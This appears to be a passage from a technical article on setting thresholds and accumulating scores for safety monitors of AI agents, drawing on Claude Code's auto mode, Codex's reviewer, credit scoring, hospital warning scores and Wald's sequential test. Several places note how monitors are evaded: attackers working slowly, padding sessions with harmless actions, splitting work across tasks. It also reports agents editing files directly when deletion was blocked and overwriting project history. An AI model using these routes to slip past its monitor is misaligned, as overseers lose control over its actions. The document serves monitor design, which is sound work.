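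Suppose a team labels 500 random double hits every month. If 2.9% are harmful, it would expect to find about 15, and between 8 and 23 in most months. If the rate fell to 0.3%, the team would find only one or two and notice at once. A fall to 2% would give about 10, which could easily happen by chance at the old rate, so the team would need several months of labels to detect it.

The size of the update should match the amount of new data. Van Calster and colleagues suggest adjusting the constant first, which raises or lowers every estimate's log-odds by the same amount. Fifteen harmful cases are enough to estimate that shift to within a factor of about 1.7 in the odds. Refitting every rule's points can correct more kinds of error, but with 15 harmful cases and 40 rules it would probably introduce larger errors than it fixed.

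## Choosing the threshold

In the running example, a double hit has a calibrated 2.9% probability of harm, but that number alone doesn't determine whether to block the action. A team can set the threshold based on how serious each kind of error is, how many actions its reviewers can handle, or what share of harmless actions it is willing to flag.

### Thresholds from costs

Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (a needless block) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (a missed harmful action). If an action has probability *p* of being harmful, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP and allowing it has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

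*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose in the running example a needless block carries a loss of 40 and a missed harmful action a loss of 200. The threshold for blocking is then 40/(40 + 200), or 16.7%. A monitor that counts overlapping hits as separate evidence gives a double hit a 33% probability of harm, so it blocks the action. The correct probability is 2.9%, so the monitor should allow the action, because the expected loss is 38.8 from blocking and only 5.8 from allowing. On the scale where 0 points means even odds and every 10 points doubles the odds, the threshold is −23 points, so the monitor can compare a calibrated total with it directly.

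Now add a reviewer who costs 1 per action and never makes a mistake. Review is cheaper than allowing the action if 200*p* is more than 1, which means a probability above 0.5%. It is cheaper than blocking if 40(1 − *p*) is more than 1, which means a probability below 97.5%. The monitor should therefore allow actions below 0.5%, send those between 0.5% and 97.5% to review, and block the rest. The 16.7% threshold applies only when no reviewer is available. These are the costs per million actions:

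| Policy | Needless blocks | Missed harm | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Block double hits | 599,400 | 110,000 | 0 | 709,400 |
| Block any hit | 1,398,600 | 70,000 | 0 | 1,468,600 |
| Review double hits | 0 | 110,000 | 15,435 | 125,435 |
| Review any hit | 0 | 70,000 | 35,615 | 105,615 |
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

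Compared with having no monitor, blocking double hits more than triples the cost, while reviewing every hit cuts it nearly in half.

A single threshold is wrong if some actions would do far more damage than others. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. A monitor that estimates severity separately from probability can likewise use a lower threshold for actions that would do more damage.

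The losses assigned to each kind of error don't have to be exact. If a needless block has a loss of 40, blocking a double hit is worthwhile only if a missed harmful action has a loss of more than 1,332. Engineers who disagree about whether a miss has a loss of 100 or 1,000 would still agree not to block.

Elkan recommends measuring every cost and benefit from the same starting point, the situation before the decision. C_FN is then the cost of allowing a harmful action minus the cost of blocking it. If the team spends 15 investigating each harmful action it blocks, C_FN falls from 200 to 185 and the threshold rises to 17.8%.

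OpenAI uses similar reasoning for a tool that reviews code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the value of reporting a possible bug as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct report saves 200 units, checking any report uses 1 and a false alarm wastes another 40. A report is then worthwhile if the probability of a real problem is above 17.1%. OpenAI doesn't publish its figures, and Trębacz and colleagues call their balance between missed bugs and false alarms an opinionated guess. They chose to miss somewhat more bugs to get fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. OpenAI prefers the opposite balance when it uses automated checks to train models, since no developer has to read the false alarms. The right threshold therefore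 depends on how the organisation uses the score, even with the same detector.

### Thresholds from capacity or a false-positive rate

A team that can't agree on costs may still know how many actions it can review. If it has time for 1,000 reviews a day, it can rank the day's actions and review the top 1,000. This requires only a good ranking. If the running example's million actions all happened in one day, the team would review 1,000 of the double hits and find about 29 harmful actions.

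With calibrated probabilities, the team could also check whether 1,000 reviews is the right number. Each review of a double hit prevents 5.8 units of expected harm at a cost of 1 unit, so the team should add reviewers. It should stop adding them once it can review all 35,615 actions with a hit, because reviewing an action with no hits prevents only 0.07 units.

A live monitor has to take its threshold from earlier traffic, so the number of flags will vary from day to day.

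A team can instead choose a false-positive rate, such as 1%, and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of harmless actions exceed. This requires a sample of harmless actions, which are plentiful. Because 99.9% of the traffic is harmless, the chosen rate also nearly determines the workload, which at 1% is about 10,000 flags per million actions. That rate may be far too high if the monitor blocks the actions it flags, but too low if it only sends them to a quick check.

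| Method | What the team needs | Calibrated probabilities? | If harm becomes ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | Error costs and probabilities | Yes, unless it tests thresholds on labelled cases | A double hit falls to 0.3%, so review no longer pays |
| Capacity | A ranking and a number of reviews | No | Reviewers check as many actions and find less harm |
| False-positive rate | A ranking and a sample of harmless actions | No | The monitor flags almost as many actions and catches less harm |

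The exception in the first row is useful for scores that rank well but aren't accurate probabilities, and Elkan recommends it for naive Bayes. A team can keep such a score, test each possible threshold on labelled cases, and choose the one with the lowest total cost. scikit-learn includes a tool for this. The labelled cases must have the same base rate as real traffic, or the team must reweight them to match. The team must also repeat the search whenever the base rate or the costs change.

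### The base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. In the running example, reviewing every hit means reviewing 650 true flags and 34,965 false ones per million actions, a precision of 1.8%. Catching all 1,000 harmful actions with the same number of false flags would raise precision to only 2.8%. If the detector still caught 650, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3.5% to 0.065% for half the flags to be right.

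Axelsson considers a small computer network that records a million log entries a day. It has two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten entries, so one entry in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless entry in 100,000, just 66% of its alarms are right. If it catches 70% of intrusions, that share falls only to 58%. But at 100 false alarms a day, at most about 2% of alarms are right.

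Axelsson assumes that one security officer, who probably has other duties, handles all the alarms. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Axelsson had no such evidence for computer security and called for more research.

This undermines the cost calculation above, which assumed a perfect reviewer. If reviewers catch only a share *r* of harmful actions and never refuse a harmless one, review is worthwhile when *p* is above 1/(200*r*). In Anthropic's test with paid testers, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. At 17%, the threshold is about 2.9%, and a double hit falls just below it. At 5%, the threshold is 10%, which no action in the running example reaches. Sending reviewers fewer, more accurate flags could therefore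 catch more harm than sending them every hit.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. A team could use a lightweight automatic check to remove most false flags before a person sees them.

### How lenders set cut-offs

FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter from a US bank regulator's examination manual dated March 2007, describes how lenders choose a cut-off score by comparing the extra revenue from approving more applicants with the cost of the extra bad loans. Some banks also send applicants who score within a band around the cut-off to a loan officer.

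The manual also describes a system with two scores. The bank accepts applicants who pass both cut-offs and rejects those who fail both. It tracks the loss rate for each combination in between and adjusts the cut-offs accordingly. A monitor with both a rule score and a language model's judgement could do the same.

The decision to lower the threshold should depend on the chance of harm in the group of actions this would add, not the average across all flagged actions. Suppose each review by a perfect reviewer in the running example costs 3 instead of 1, so review is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is above 1.5%. Single hits have only a 1.0% chance of being harmful, so they should not be reviewed. Flagging every hit still has a precision of 1.8%, because double hits raise the average. Reviewing only double hits saves 43,695 per million actions, compared with 23,155 for reviewing every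 hit.

Verbraken, Bravo and colleagues (2014), in *Development and application of consumer credit scoring models using profit-based classification measures*, derive the most profitable cut-off from the distribution of scores. It is the score at which

likelihood ratio of default = odds against default × (profit lost on a refused good borrower / loss avoided on a refused defaulter)

This is the cost rule in another form. In the running example, blocking requires a likelihood ratio of at least 999 × 40/200, or about 200. A double hit has a ratio of 30, so it isn't enough to block the action.

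Verbraken and colleagues tested three cut-offs on loans that a government organisation had made to small businesses. They used the same logistic regression scores each time, so any difference in profit came from the cut-off. Among returning borrowers, profit was €3.53 million with a cut-off based on average costs, €3.65 million with the most accurate cut-off, and €3.69 million with the one that maximised expected profit. The profit-maximising cut-off resulted in about 1,750 more loans than the average-cost one but less profit per loan (€200 against €211), because the additional loans included borderline borrowers who still added to total profit. Among new borrowers, profit differed by only €17 across the three cut-offs.

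The profit-based method accounts for how much lenders lose on each default, which varies because some defaulters eventually repay everything. When Verbraken and colleagues replaced the real distribution of losses with a standard statistical distribution, profit fell by about 10% in one case. Small errors in the assumed return on each loan made little difference. For a monitor, this suggests spending more effort on estimating the damage from harmful actions than on estimating the exact loss from a needless block.

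Whether a score is good enough also depends on the target. *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be* (2026) tested a scorecard with a Gini coefficient of 0.602 on German credit data. This was below the 0.666 needed to meet a typical operating target when 10% of applicants are bad risks, but above the 0.536 needed to meet a profit target. A fixed minimum AUROC would not suit every use of an agent monitor either, because a score that is good enough for choosing which actions to review may be much too weak for blocking them.

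### Hospital triggers and hard overrides

The two main thresholds in NEWS, the hospital early-warning score, are totals of 5 and 7. Hospitals commonly escalate a patient's care at a total of 5, or when a single measurement scores 3, and respond to a total of 7 as an emergency. The single-measurement rule is a hard override, meaning a rule that decides the outcome whatever the total.

In *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025) measured what this override adds. Their study covered 511 frail older patients in three Belgian hospitals and 348 events, such as unexpected deaths, transfers to intensive care and urgent treatments. They also tested GEWS, their own version of the score, which uses different ranges for older patients and adds points for pain.

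| Trigger | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Alarms followed by an event within 12 hours | Pre-event observations that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 5 or more | 10.1 | 36.5% | 30.3% |
| NEWS of 5 or more, or a single 3 | 17.1 | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| GEWS of 5 or more | 8.9 | 49.7% | 36.2% |
| GEWS of 5 or more, or a single 3 | 15.0 | 32.3% | 39.7% |

Over ten days on a 24-bed ward, adding the single-3 trigger to GEWS would find about one more event and raise about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. For NEWS, the table implies 10 or 11 extra alarms for each extra event. About 7% of the extra GEWS alarms came before an event, barely more than the roughly 6% of all observations that did. Baeyens and colleagues also report that an event followed only 5 of 297 observations with a single 3 (1.7%), a lower rate than their table implies.

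Too many alarms can make staff distrust the score. In *Abandoning the National Early Warning Score in our district general hospital* (Mylrea Lowndes, Mercer and Robinson, 2014), doctors at an English hospital report that NEWS led to many escalations that staff thought unnecessary, and that the resulting loss of faith was potentially dangerous. On one day, NEWS rated 46 patients as high risk, while a commercial score rated 36 of them as high risk. The doctors had no clinical concerns about the other ten, but they didn't report what happened to those patients. The hospital switched to the commercial score, but the doctors didn't check whether it missed patients whom NEWS had also missed.

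Single triggers have worked better at a US veterans' hospital, where nurses call an emergency team if a patient shows any one of 14 warning signs. Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025) examined 182 of these calls in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*. Only 5.5% of the patients would have had a NEWS total of 7 or more, yet 67% moved to a higher level of care. By contrast, the Veterans Health Administration advises in its own version of NEWS that a single score of 3 should not prompt intervention by itself.

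Gazmuri and colleagues conclude that their system outperformed NEWS, but they counted only patients whom the single signs had flagged, so the study can't show which patients those signs missed. They also compared the system with a NEWS total of 7, not with the lower NEWS triggers. Nearly half of the signs that prompted calls, including general concern about the patient's condition, weren't in NEWS. The system may have worked well because nurses could act on information that NEWS leaves out, rather than because one sign was enough to prompt a call.

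For an agent monitor, a hard override makes the most sense when the score leaves out an important fact or when a single miss would be disastrous. A team can judge an override by the actions that only it flags. Suppose the running example's monitor already blocks double hits, and the team adds an override that blocks every action with a secret in its outgoing data (rule B). The override blocks 5,045 more actions, 50 of them harmful. It is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 100 times as bad as a needless block.

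Some leaks are that harmful. Claude Code's auto mode has a category of hard denies, which includes sending code or secrets outside the organisation. The classifier is meant to never approve these actions, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

An override can also trigger a further check instead of a block. Baeyens and colleagues recommend dropping the single-3 alarm for GEWS and having nurses immediately recheck all the patient's vital signs instead. A monitor could similarly run a slower check on an action after one serious hit.

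### Net benefit

A team that hasn't settled on costs can compare monitors over a range of thresholds using net benefit, a measure from medical statistics. For a threshold probability *t* and *n* actions,

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The last factor is the cost ratio that the threshold implies. Someone who would flag an action at 2% but no lower is treating one harmful action caught as worth 49 false flags, so each false flag cancels 1/49 of a true one. The running example gives these figures per million actions:

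| Threshold | Flag everything | Flag any hit | Flag double hits | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −4,020 | 474 | 375 | 0 |
| 2% | −19,388 | −64 | 144 | 0 |
| 16.7% | −198,800 | −6,343 | −2,547 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5%, flagging any hit is worth as much as catching 474 harmful actions with no false flags. At 2%, flagging only double hits is better, and at 16.7%, flagging nothing is best.

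A decision curve plots these values for every threshold the team might reasonably choose. If one monitor has the highest curve over the whole range, the team can pick it without agreeing on exactly how to weigh missed risky actions against false alarms. If the curves cross, the choice depends on that weighting, and the plot shows which range of thresholds the team needs to discuss.

Unlike AUROC, net benefit penalises poor calibration. A monitor using the double-counted estimate of 33% would flag double hits at a threshold of 16.7% and have a net benefit of −2,547, which is worse than having no monitor. A correctly calibrated monitor would flag nothing and score 0.

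Net benefit depends on the base rate, so a team using a test set in which half the actions are harmful should reweight the cases before calculating it. The basic formula also gives every harmful action equal weight. If severity varies a lot, the team should weight each true positive by the damage it prevented.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode uses two thresholds in sequence. According to Anthropic, a fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

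| | False positives (10,000 real tool calls) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the first stage would flag 934 harmful and 84,915 harmless actions per million, a precision of 1.1%. The second stage would keep 830 of the harmful actions and 3,996 of the harmless ones flagged, raising precision to 17%. It would therefore avoid about 81,000 needless blocks but let through 104 more harmful actions. Ignoring computing costs, this is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. The estimate is rough because the difference in miss rates, 6.6% for the first stage alone and 17% for both stages, comes to only about five of the 52 cases.

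Auto mode also makes false positives less disruptive. A blocked agent can try another approach, so Anthropic counts the loss as a single retry. If a needless block in the running example had a cost of 1 instead of 40, the threshold would fall from 16.7% to 0.5%. Blocking every hit would then have a total cost of 104,965 per million actions, slightly less than having a perfect reviewer check them all. Making blocks less disruptive can be as useful as improving the detector.

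A lower threshold might not prevent many of the remaining misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, after comparing it with the paid testers. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. This is strong evidence that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than people who approve by habit. However, the published comparison doesn't include how many harmless commands each would have blocked in the same test, so we can't tell which had the better balance of errors.

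Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A language model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

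OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. The high approval rate shows that the reviewer rarely interrupts people, but it doesn't show how many of the seven denials were correct.

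Harder cases can increase both kinds of error. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Among the 160 actions that the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's figures for ordinary use. Since the paper was published in April 2026, Anthropic has given the classifier more information about the systems it protects. On tasks like these, moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the classifier would need to get better at distinguishing actions it should block from those it should allow.

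The threshold also has no effect on actions that the classifier doesn't check. Auto mode allows file edits inside the project folder without a check, and these made up 36.8% of the 253 actions in the test. With these edits included, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, agents often edited the underlying files instead, which had the same effect.

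## Scoring a long run of actions

The false-positive rates so far describe single actions, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. Claude Code's auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 harmless actions is

1 − (1 − 0.004)^200 = 1 − 0.449 = 55%

At the same rate, the chance is 8% for a session of 20 actions and 98% for one of 1,000. In the running example, flagging double hits has a false-positive rate of 1.5% per action, so it would flag 95% of harmless 200-action sessions. To flag only 1% of those sessions, the rate would have to be about 0.005% per action, or one false alarm in 20,000 actions.

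Real errors tend to cluster, because an agent often repeats whatever caused the first false alarm. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a 200-action session has 0.8 false alarms on average, however they are spread. If they always come in groups of four, sessions average 0.2 groups, and only 18% have any false alarm. But clustering increases the share of harmless sessions flagged by a monitor that requires several flags. Only 4.7% of harmless sessions have three or more false alarms if errors are independent, compared with 18% if they come in groups of four. A team should therefore count how many harmless sessions its monitor flags instead of calculating the figure from the rate per action.

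### Ways to accumulate points

Suppose a hit on rule A scores 3 points and a hit on rule B scores 5, as in the hand-set example. A harmless action then scores 0.19 points on average. These are the average scores of harmless sessions under five methods, if actions are independent:

| Method | 50 actions | 200 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single score | 5.4 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Running total | 9.5 | 38 | 190 |
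| Total that levels off at 100 | 9 | 32 | 85 |
| Sum of the last 20 actions | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Total that shrinks by 10% before each action | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

A running total with no decay flags any agent that works long enough. Here it would pass 100 points after about 530 harmless actions. Using the highest single score avoids this buildup, but it misses an attack spread across several low-scoring actions.

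A score that levels off near its maximum still rises with every risky action. Sematext's *Risk Scores & Priorities* describes a session score for AI agents in which each risky event moves the total towards 100, by less the closer it already is. This is meant to keep a long session of small findings from looking critical. Sematext doesn't give the formula, but noisy-OR fits the description. Under that formula, 16 Medium events (10 points each) would reach 81 and count as Critical, while a single Critical event (30 points) would leave the session labelled Clean. Sematext also calculates the score only when the session ends, so it can't be used to block actions during the session.

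*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) also combines the scores of an agent's steps with noisy-OR, and proves that the result lies between the highest score and the sum. It sets the threshold using whole labelled runs, so the steps within a run need not be independent. The method limits how many failed runs the monitor accepts, as a share of all runs. This limit is weak when failures are rare. If one run in 1,000 fails, a monitor that accepts everything already meets a 1% limit.

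A window counts only recent events. Splunk has two default rules of this kind for users and machines. One triggers when the points from the last 24 hours add up to more than 100. An agent that took 1,000 harmless actions a day would average 190 points and trigger it nearly every day. The other triggers, regardless of points, when alerts from the last seven days include at least three different attack tactics and come from at least four different detection sources. Repeating one action doesn't raise either count, but an agent with varied duties might still reach both thresholds in a normal week.

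Windows and decay keep the average score steady, but every new action is another chance to cross the threshold. They also let an attacker avoid being flagged by working slowly.

*FinHarness* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for finance agents, uses both a decaying score and a sum over recent actions. Its running score for the user's messages is the higher of the new message's score and 0.7 times the previous running score. A weak signal of 0.30 therefore falls to 0.21 after one quiet turn. After a stronger signal, such as a made-up approval code, the score stops decaying for the rest of the session. The monitor separately adds up the scores of the last five tool calls, and a total above 1.0 sends the next check to a stronger language model. In one attack, five calls scored 0.22 each, so none looked alarming alone, but the total reached 1.10.

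In the full test, however, the window didn't distinguish attacks from harmless cases. It sent 19.8% of the calls in attacks and 20.3% of those in harmless cases to the stronger model. One likely reason is that any call to the most privileged tools scores at least 0.80, and two such calls pass the threshold even in a legitimate transfer. *FinHarness* as a whole cut the attack success rate from 38.3% to 15.0%, but other parts of the system probably account for most of that reduction.

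### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, adds up the log likelihood ratios of all actions, including those with no hits. It stops when the total reaches an upper or lower bound.

For a session, the two hypotheses are that the session is harmless and that it is compromised. Suppose that 10% of the actions in a compromised session are harmful and the rest are ordinary. The running example then gives:

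| Rules that fired | Compromised session | Harmless session | Likelihood ratio | Added to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.35% | 96.5% | 0.94 | −0.07 |
| Exactly one | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.9 | +0.64 |
| Both | 5.85% | 1.5% | 3.9 | +1.36 |

The bounds depend only on the error rates the team will accept. Let α be the share of harmless sessions that raise an alarm, β the share of compromised sessions that the test clears, and *U* the likelihood ratio at which it raises an alarm. Every sequence of actions that ends in an alarm is at least *U* times as likely in a compromised session as in a harmless one. Adding up all those sequences gives

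1 − β ≥ *U* × α, so *U* ≤ (1 − β)/α

The same argument for the ratio *L* at which the test clears a session gives

β ≤ *L* × (1 − α), so *L* ≥ β/(1 − α)

Wald used these limits as the bounds themselves, since the total usually overshoots a bound by only a little. For 1% false alarms and 10% misses, they are

upper bound = ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.50

lower bound = ln(0.10/0.99) = −2.29

Because of the overshoot, the real rates can differ slightly from the targets, but they can't exceed 1.1% for false alarms or 10.1% for misses.

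The average number of actions needed is roughly the average final total divided by the average change per action. For a compromised session, that is (0.9 × 4.50 − 0.1 × 2.29)/0.0445, or about 86 actions, of which eight or nine are harmful. A harmless session takes about 73 actions. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the test to check whether a new version of an agent has become less reliable. It cites Wald and Wolfowitz's proof that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

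The 1% limit covers the whole session, however long it lasts, but it doesn't account for the base rate. If one session in 1,000 is compromised, only about 8% of the alarms will be right. At that base rate, a team that wants to act only when the probability of compromise is above 16.7% needs a likelihood ratio of about 200, which raises the upper bound to 5.3.

The lower bound is risky for agents because an attacker could take over after the test has cleared a session, which in this example takes 35 actions without a hit. A team can instead keep the test running and reset the total to 0 whenever it falls below 0. This is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting a change partway through a process. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating language model monitoring as a change-detection problem.

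CUSUM has no fixed false-alarm rate per session, because a long enough run will set it off. If actions are independent, a threshold of *b* guarantees an average of at least *e*^*b* harmless actions before a false alarm. A threshold of 4.50 guarantees an average of only 90, though the actual average is usually higher. Guaranteeing 20,000 requires a threshold of 9.9.

### Catching port scanners

*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) uses Wald's test to detect port scans, in which an attacker tries many addresses on a network to find vulnerable servers. Scanners don't know which addresses are in use, so most of their connections fail. The paper assumes that 80% of an ordinary visitor's connections succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds that a visitor is scanning by 4, and each success divides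 them by 4.

With targets of 1% false alarms and 1% misses, the upper bound is a ratio of 99. Three failures in a row give 64 and four give 256, so the test needs at least four observations. The theory predicts an average of 5.4 for a scanner. On a day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the test compared with two existing systems as follows:

| | Wald's test | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
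| Scanners caught | 96.0% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
| Flags that were right | 96.3% | 100% | 61.5% |
| Average addresses tried before detection | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

Bro waited for 20 different addresses, and Snort for five within 60 seconds, which a patient attacker could avoid.

The share of scanners caught overstates how well Wald's test works, because Jung and colleagues had labelled 692 of the 813 scanners themselves. They did so mainly when at least 80% of a scanner's connections failed, and the test also measures failed connections. They acknowledge that this is nearly circular. The other 121 scanners are better evidence because Bro had identified them separately. Wald's test caught all 121, after an average of 4.0 addresses compared with 21.4 for Bro. It also flagged 30 of 2,811 visitors labelled as benign, close to the 1% target, and most of these false alarms were web crawlers and proxies.

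### Repeated hits from one cause

Adding log ratios across actions assumes that, within each kind of session, one action's rule hits don't affect the next action's. Suppose a harmless job logs in to the same service four times, setting off both rules each time. Each login multiplies the odds by 3.9, so the four together multiply them by 231, and the total score of 5.44 raises an alarm. If the job was always going to log in four times, the last three logins add no evidence, so adding their scores counts the same evidence repeatedly, as happens with overlapping rules.

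The false-alarm limit holds without full independence, as long as the chance of a failure in an unattacked system never exceeds the assumed rate, whatever has happened so far. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves this for an alarm based on likelihood ratios that counts safety failures over a series of tasks. The login job violates even this weaker condition, because the test assumes a 1.5% chance of a double hit, but right after a double hit the chance of another may be 50%.

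Resetting the total after each task, or after a reviewer clears an alarm, stops old hits from counting forever. Resetting doesn't help when repeated hits all come within one task, and the same job can build up to another alarm after the reset. An attacker can also spread the work over several tasks to keep each total low.

Grouping hits by cause keeps repeats from adding to the score. Jung and colleagues count only a visitor's first attempt to reach each address, so 1,000 failed attempts to reach one server count once. An agent monitor could similarly count each combination of rule, file and destination once per session. This would reduce the four logins to a single hit worth 1.36. But a group may hide something new, such as different data in a fifth transfer to the same address.

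A model of the session's state still counts repeated hits, but weights each one by how much evidence it adds. Suppose a double hit is followed by another 50% of the time in harmless sessions and 60% in compromised ones. Each repeat then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and adds only 0.18, so the four logins total 1.91.

An attacker can still pad a session with harmless actions. In the example, 21 actions without a hit cancel a double hit. Jung and colleagues describe the same weakness, noting that a scanner could mix in connections to servers it knows are running.

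### Learning the whole sequence

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether an agent's run will fail without assuming that its steps are independent. A separate model scores each step, and a classifier learns from labelled runs how likely failure is given all the scores so far. Dividing the odds of failure by the prior odds gives a likelihood ratio for the sequence so far. *E-valuator* records the highest ratio that each successful run reaches and sets the threshold so that few successful runs exceed it.

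The tests used wrong answers instead of harmful actions. On one question-answering data set, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, the method caught 78% of failing runs and flagged 31% of successful ones. Applying a threshold of 0.4 to the raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but flagged 60% of successful ones. Recalibrating each step's score didn't reliably keep false alarms within the limit either, because a step's calibrated score doesn't measure how often a whole run will cross the threshold. Setting the threshold for a 1% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 299 successful runs, and learning the ratio also requires failed runs.

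The simpler method, which flags a run when its worst single score crosses a threshold also set on whole runs, caught only 36% on that data set. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found it more competitive in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026). On maths problems, it caught somewhat fewer wrong answers than the sequential method but caught them earlier, after about half the steps. On one of two sets of harmful text, it caught more. A team with few labelled sessions could reasonably start with the worst single score and see whether accumulating evidence improves on it.

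Other 2026 monitors use recurrent networks, which update a stored summary of the run after every step. Before each proposed action takes place, *DreamGuard* (2026) uses the summary to score both the action and the run so far. *PrefixGuard* (2026) learns from the final outcomes of runs, so nobody has to label each step.

### A budget for the worst outcomes

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent's whole workflow a single risk budget of 20. Rules and a language model assign a risk score to each step, and the scores add up without decay. Before a step, the monitor samples 200 possible outcomes and averages the risk scores of roughly the worst 5%. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, the monitor rejects the step and the agent tries another. After repeated rejections, usually three, the workflow ends with a safe fallback response.

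Averaging only the worst outcomes matters when disasters are rare. If 188 of the 200 sampled outcomes have a harm score of 1 and the other 12 have a score of 30, the overall average is 2.7, well within the budget. The average of the worst 5% is 30, so the monitor rejects the step.

Across four language models, the method cut the average success rate of attacks in the user's prompt from 76.9% to 45.2%, while the best other defence tested cut it to 63.9%. For GPT-4o, the rate was 40% with the full method, 72% with an ordinary average and 73% with no budget. These results support limiting bad outcomes, but they don't show that a shared budget works better than a separate limit for each step.

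Within the worst 5% of outcomes, the paper's method gives more weight to the worse ones. In another comparison, removing these weights raised GPT-4o's rate to 68%. The published formula makes the largest weight only about 5% bigger than the smallest, which seems too small a difference to explain the increase.

Pan and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 36.7% on another benchmark, but this equals the share of tasks the agent failed to complete. The undefended agent has a rate of 43.3% by the same measure, even though it has no monitor to raise false alarms. Tasks without an attack give better evidence. On these, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 80.0% to 79.5%.

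That result may not hold for longer workflows, because small scores add up against the budget, as they do in any running total. Under the paper's rules, a plain read scores 0.4 before the language model's adjustment, so 50 harmless reads would use up the budget.

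## What direct comparisons have found

A fitted model can do better than a hand-set point score because it has better weights, because it uses more information, or because its output matches observed frequencies. The reason matters because a team can often copy better weights into its existing point score, while using more information requires new logging and calibration requires labelled outcomes. Few studies separate these three reasons, and many report only AUROC, which can't show any benefit from calibration.

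### Learned weights for firewall rules

The test that best isolates the effect of weights used the Core Rule Set, whose firewall rules are worth 2 to 5 points each. In *ModSec-Learn*, Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024) kept the rules for SQL injection but replaced their points with weights fitted to data. The models were told only which rules had fired. Scano and colleagues fitted them on 20,000 harmless samples and 20,000 attacks, and tested them on 5,000 of each.

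They compared the methods at thresholds that flagged 1% of the harmless test samples. These are the shares of attacks caught at each paranoia level, the setting that controls how many rules run:

| Paranoia level | Rules | Hand-set points | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 51 | 75.5% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 58 | 68.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
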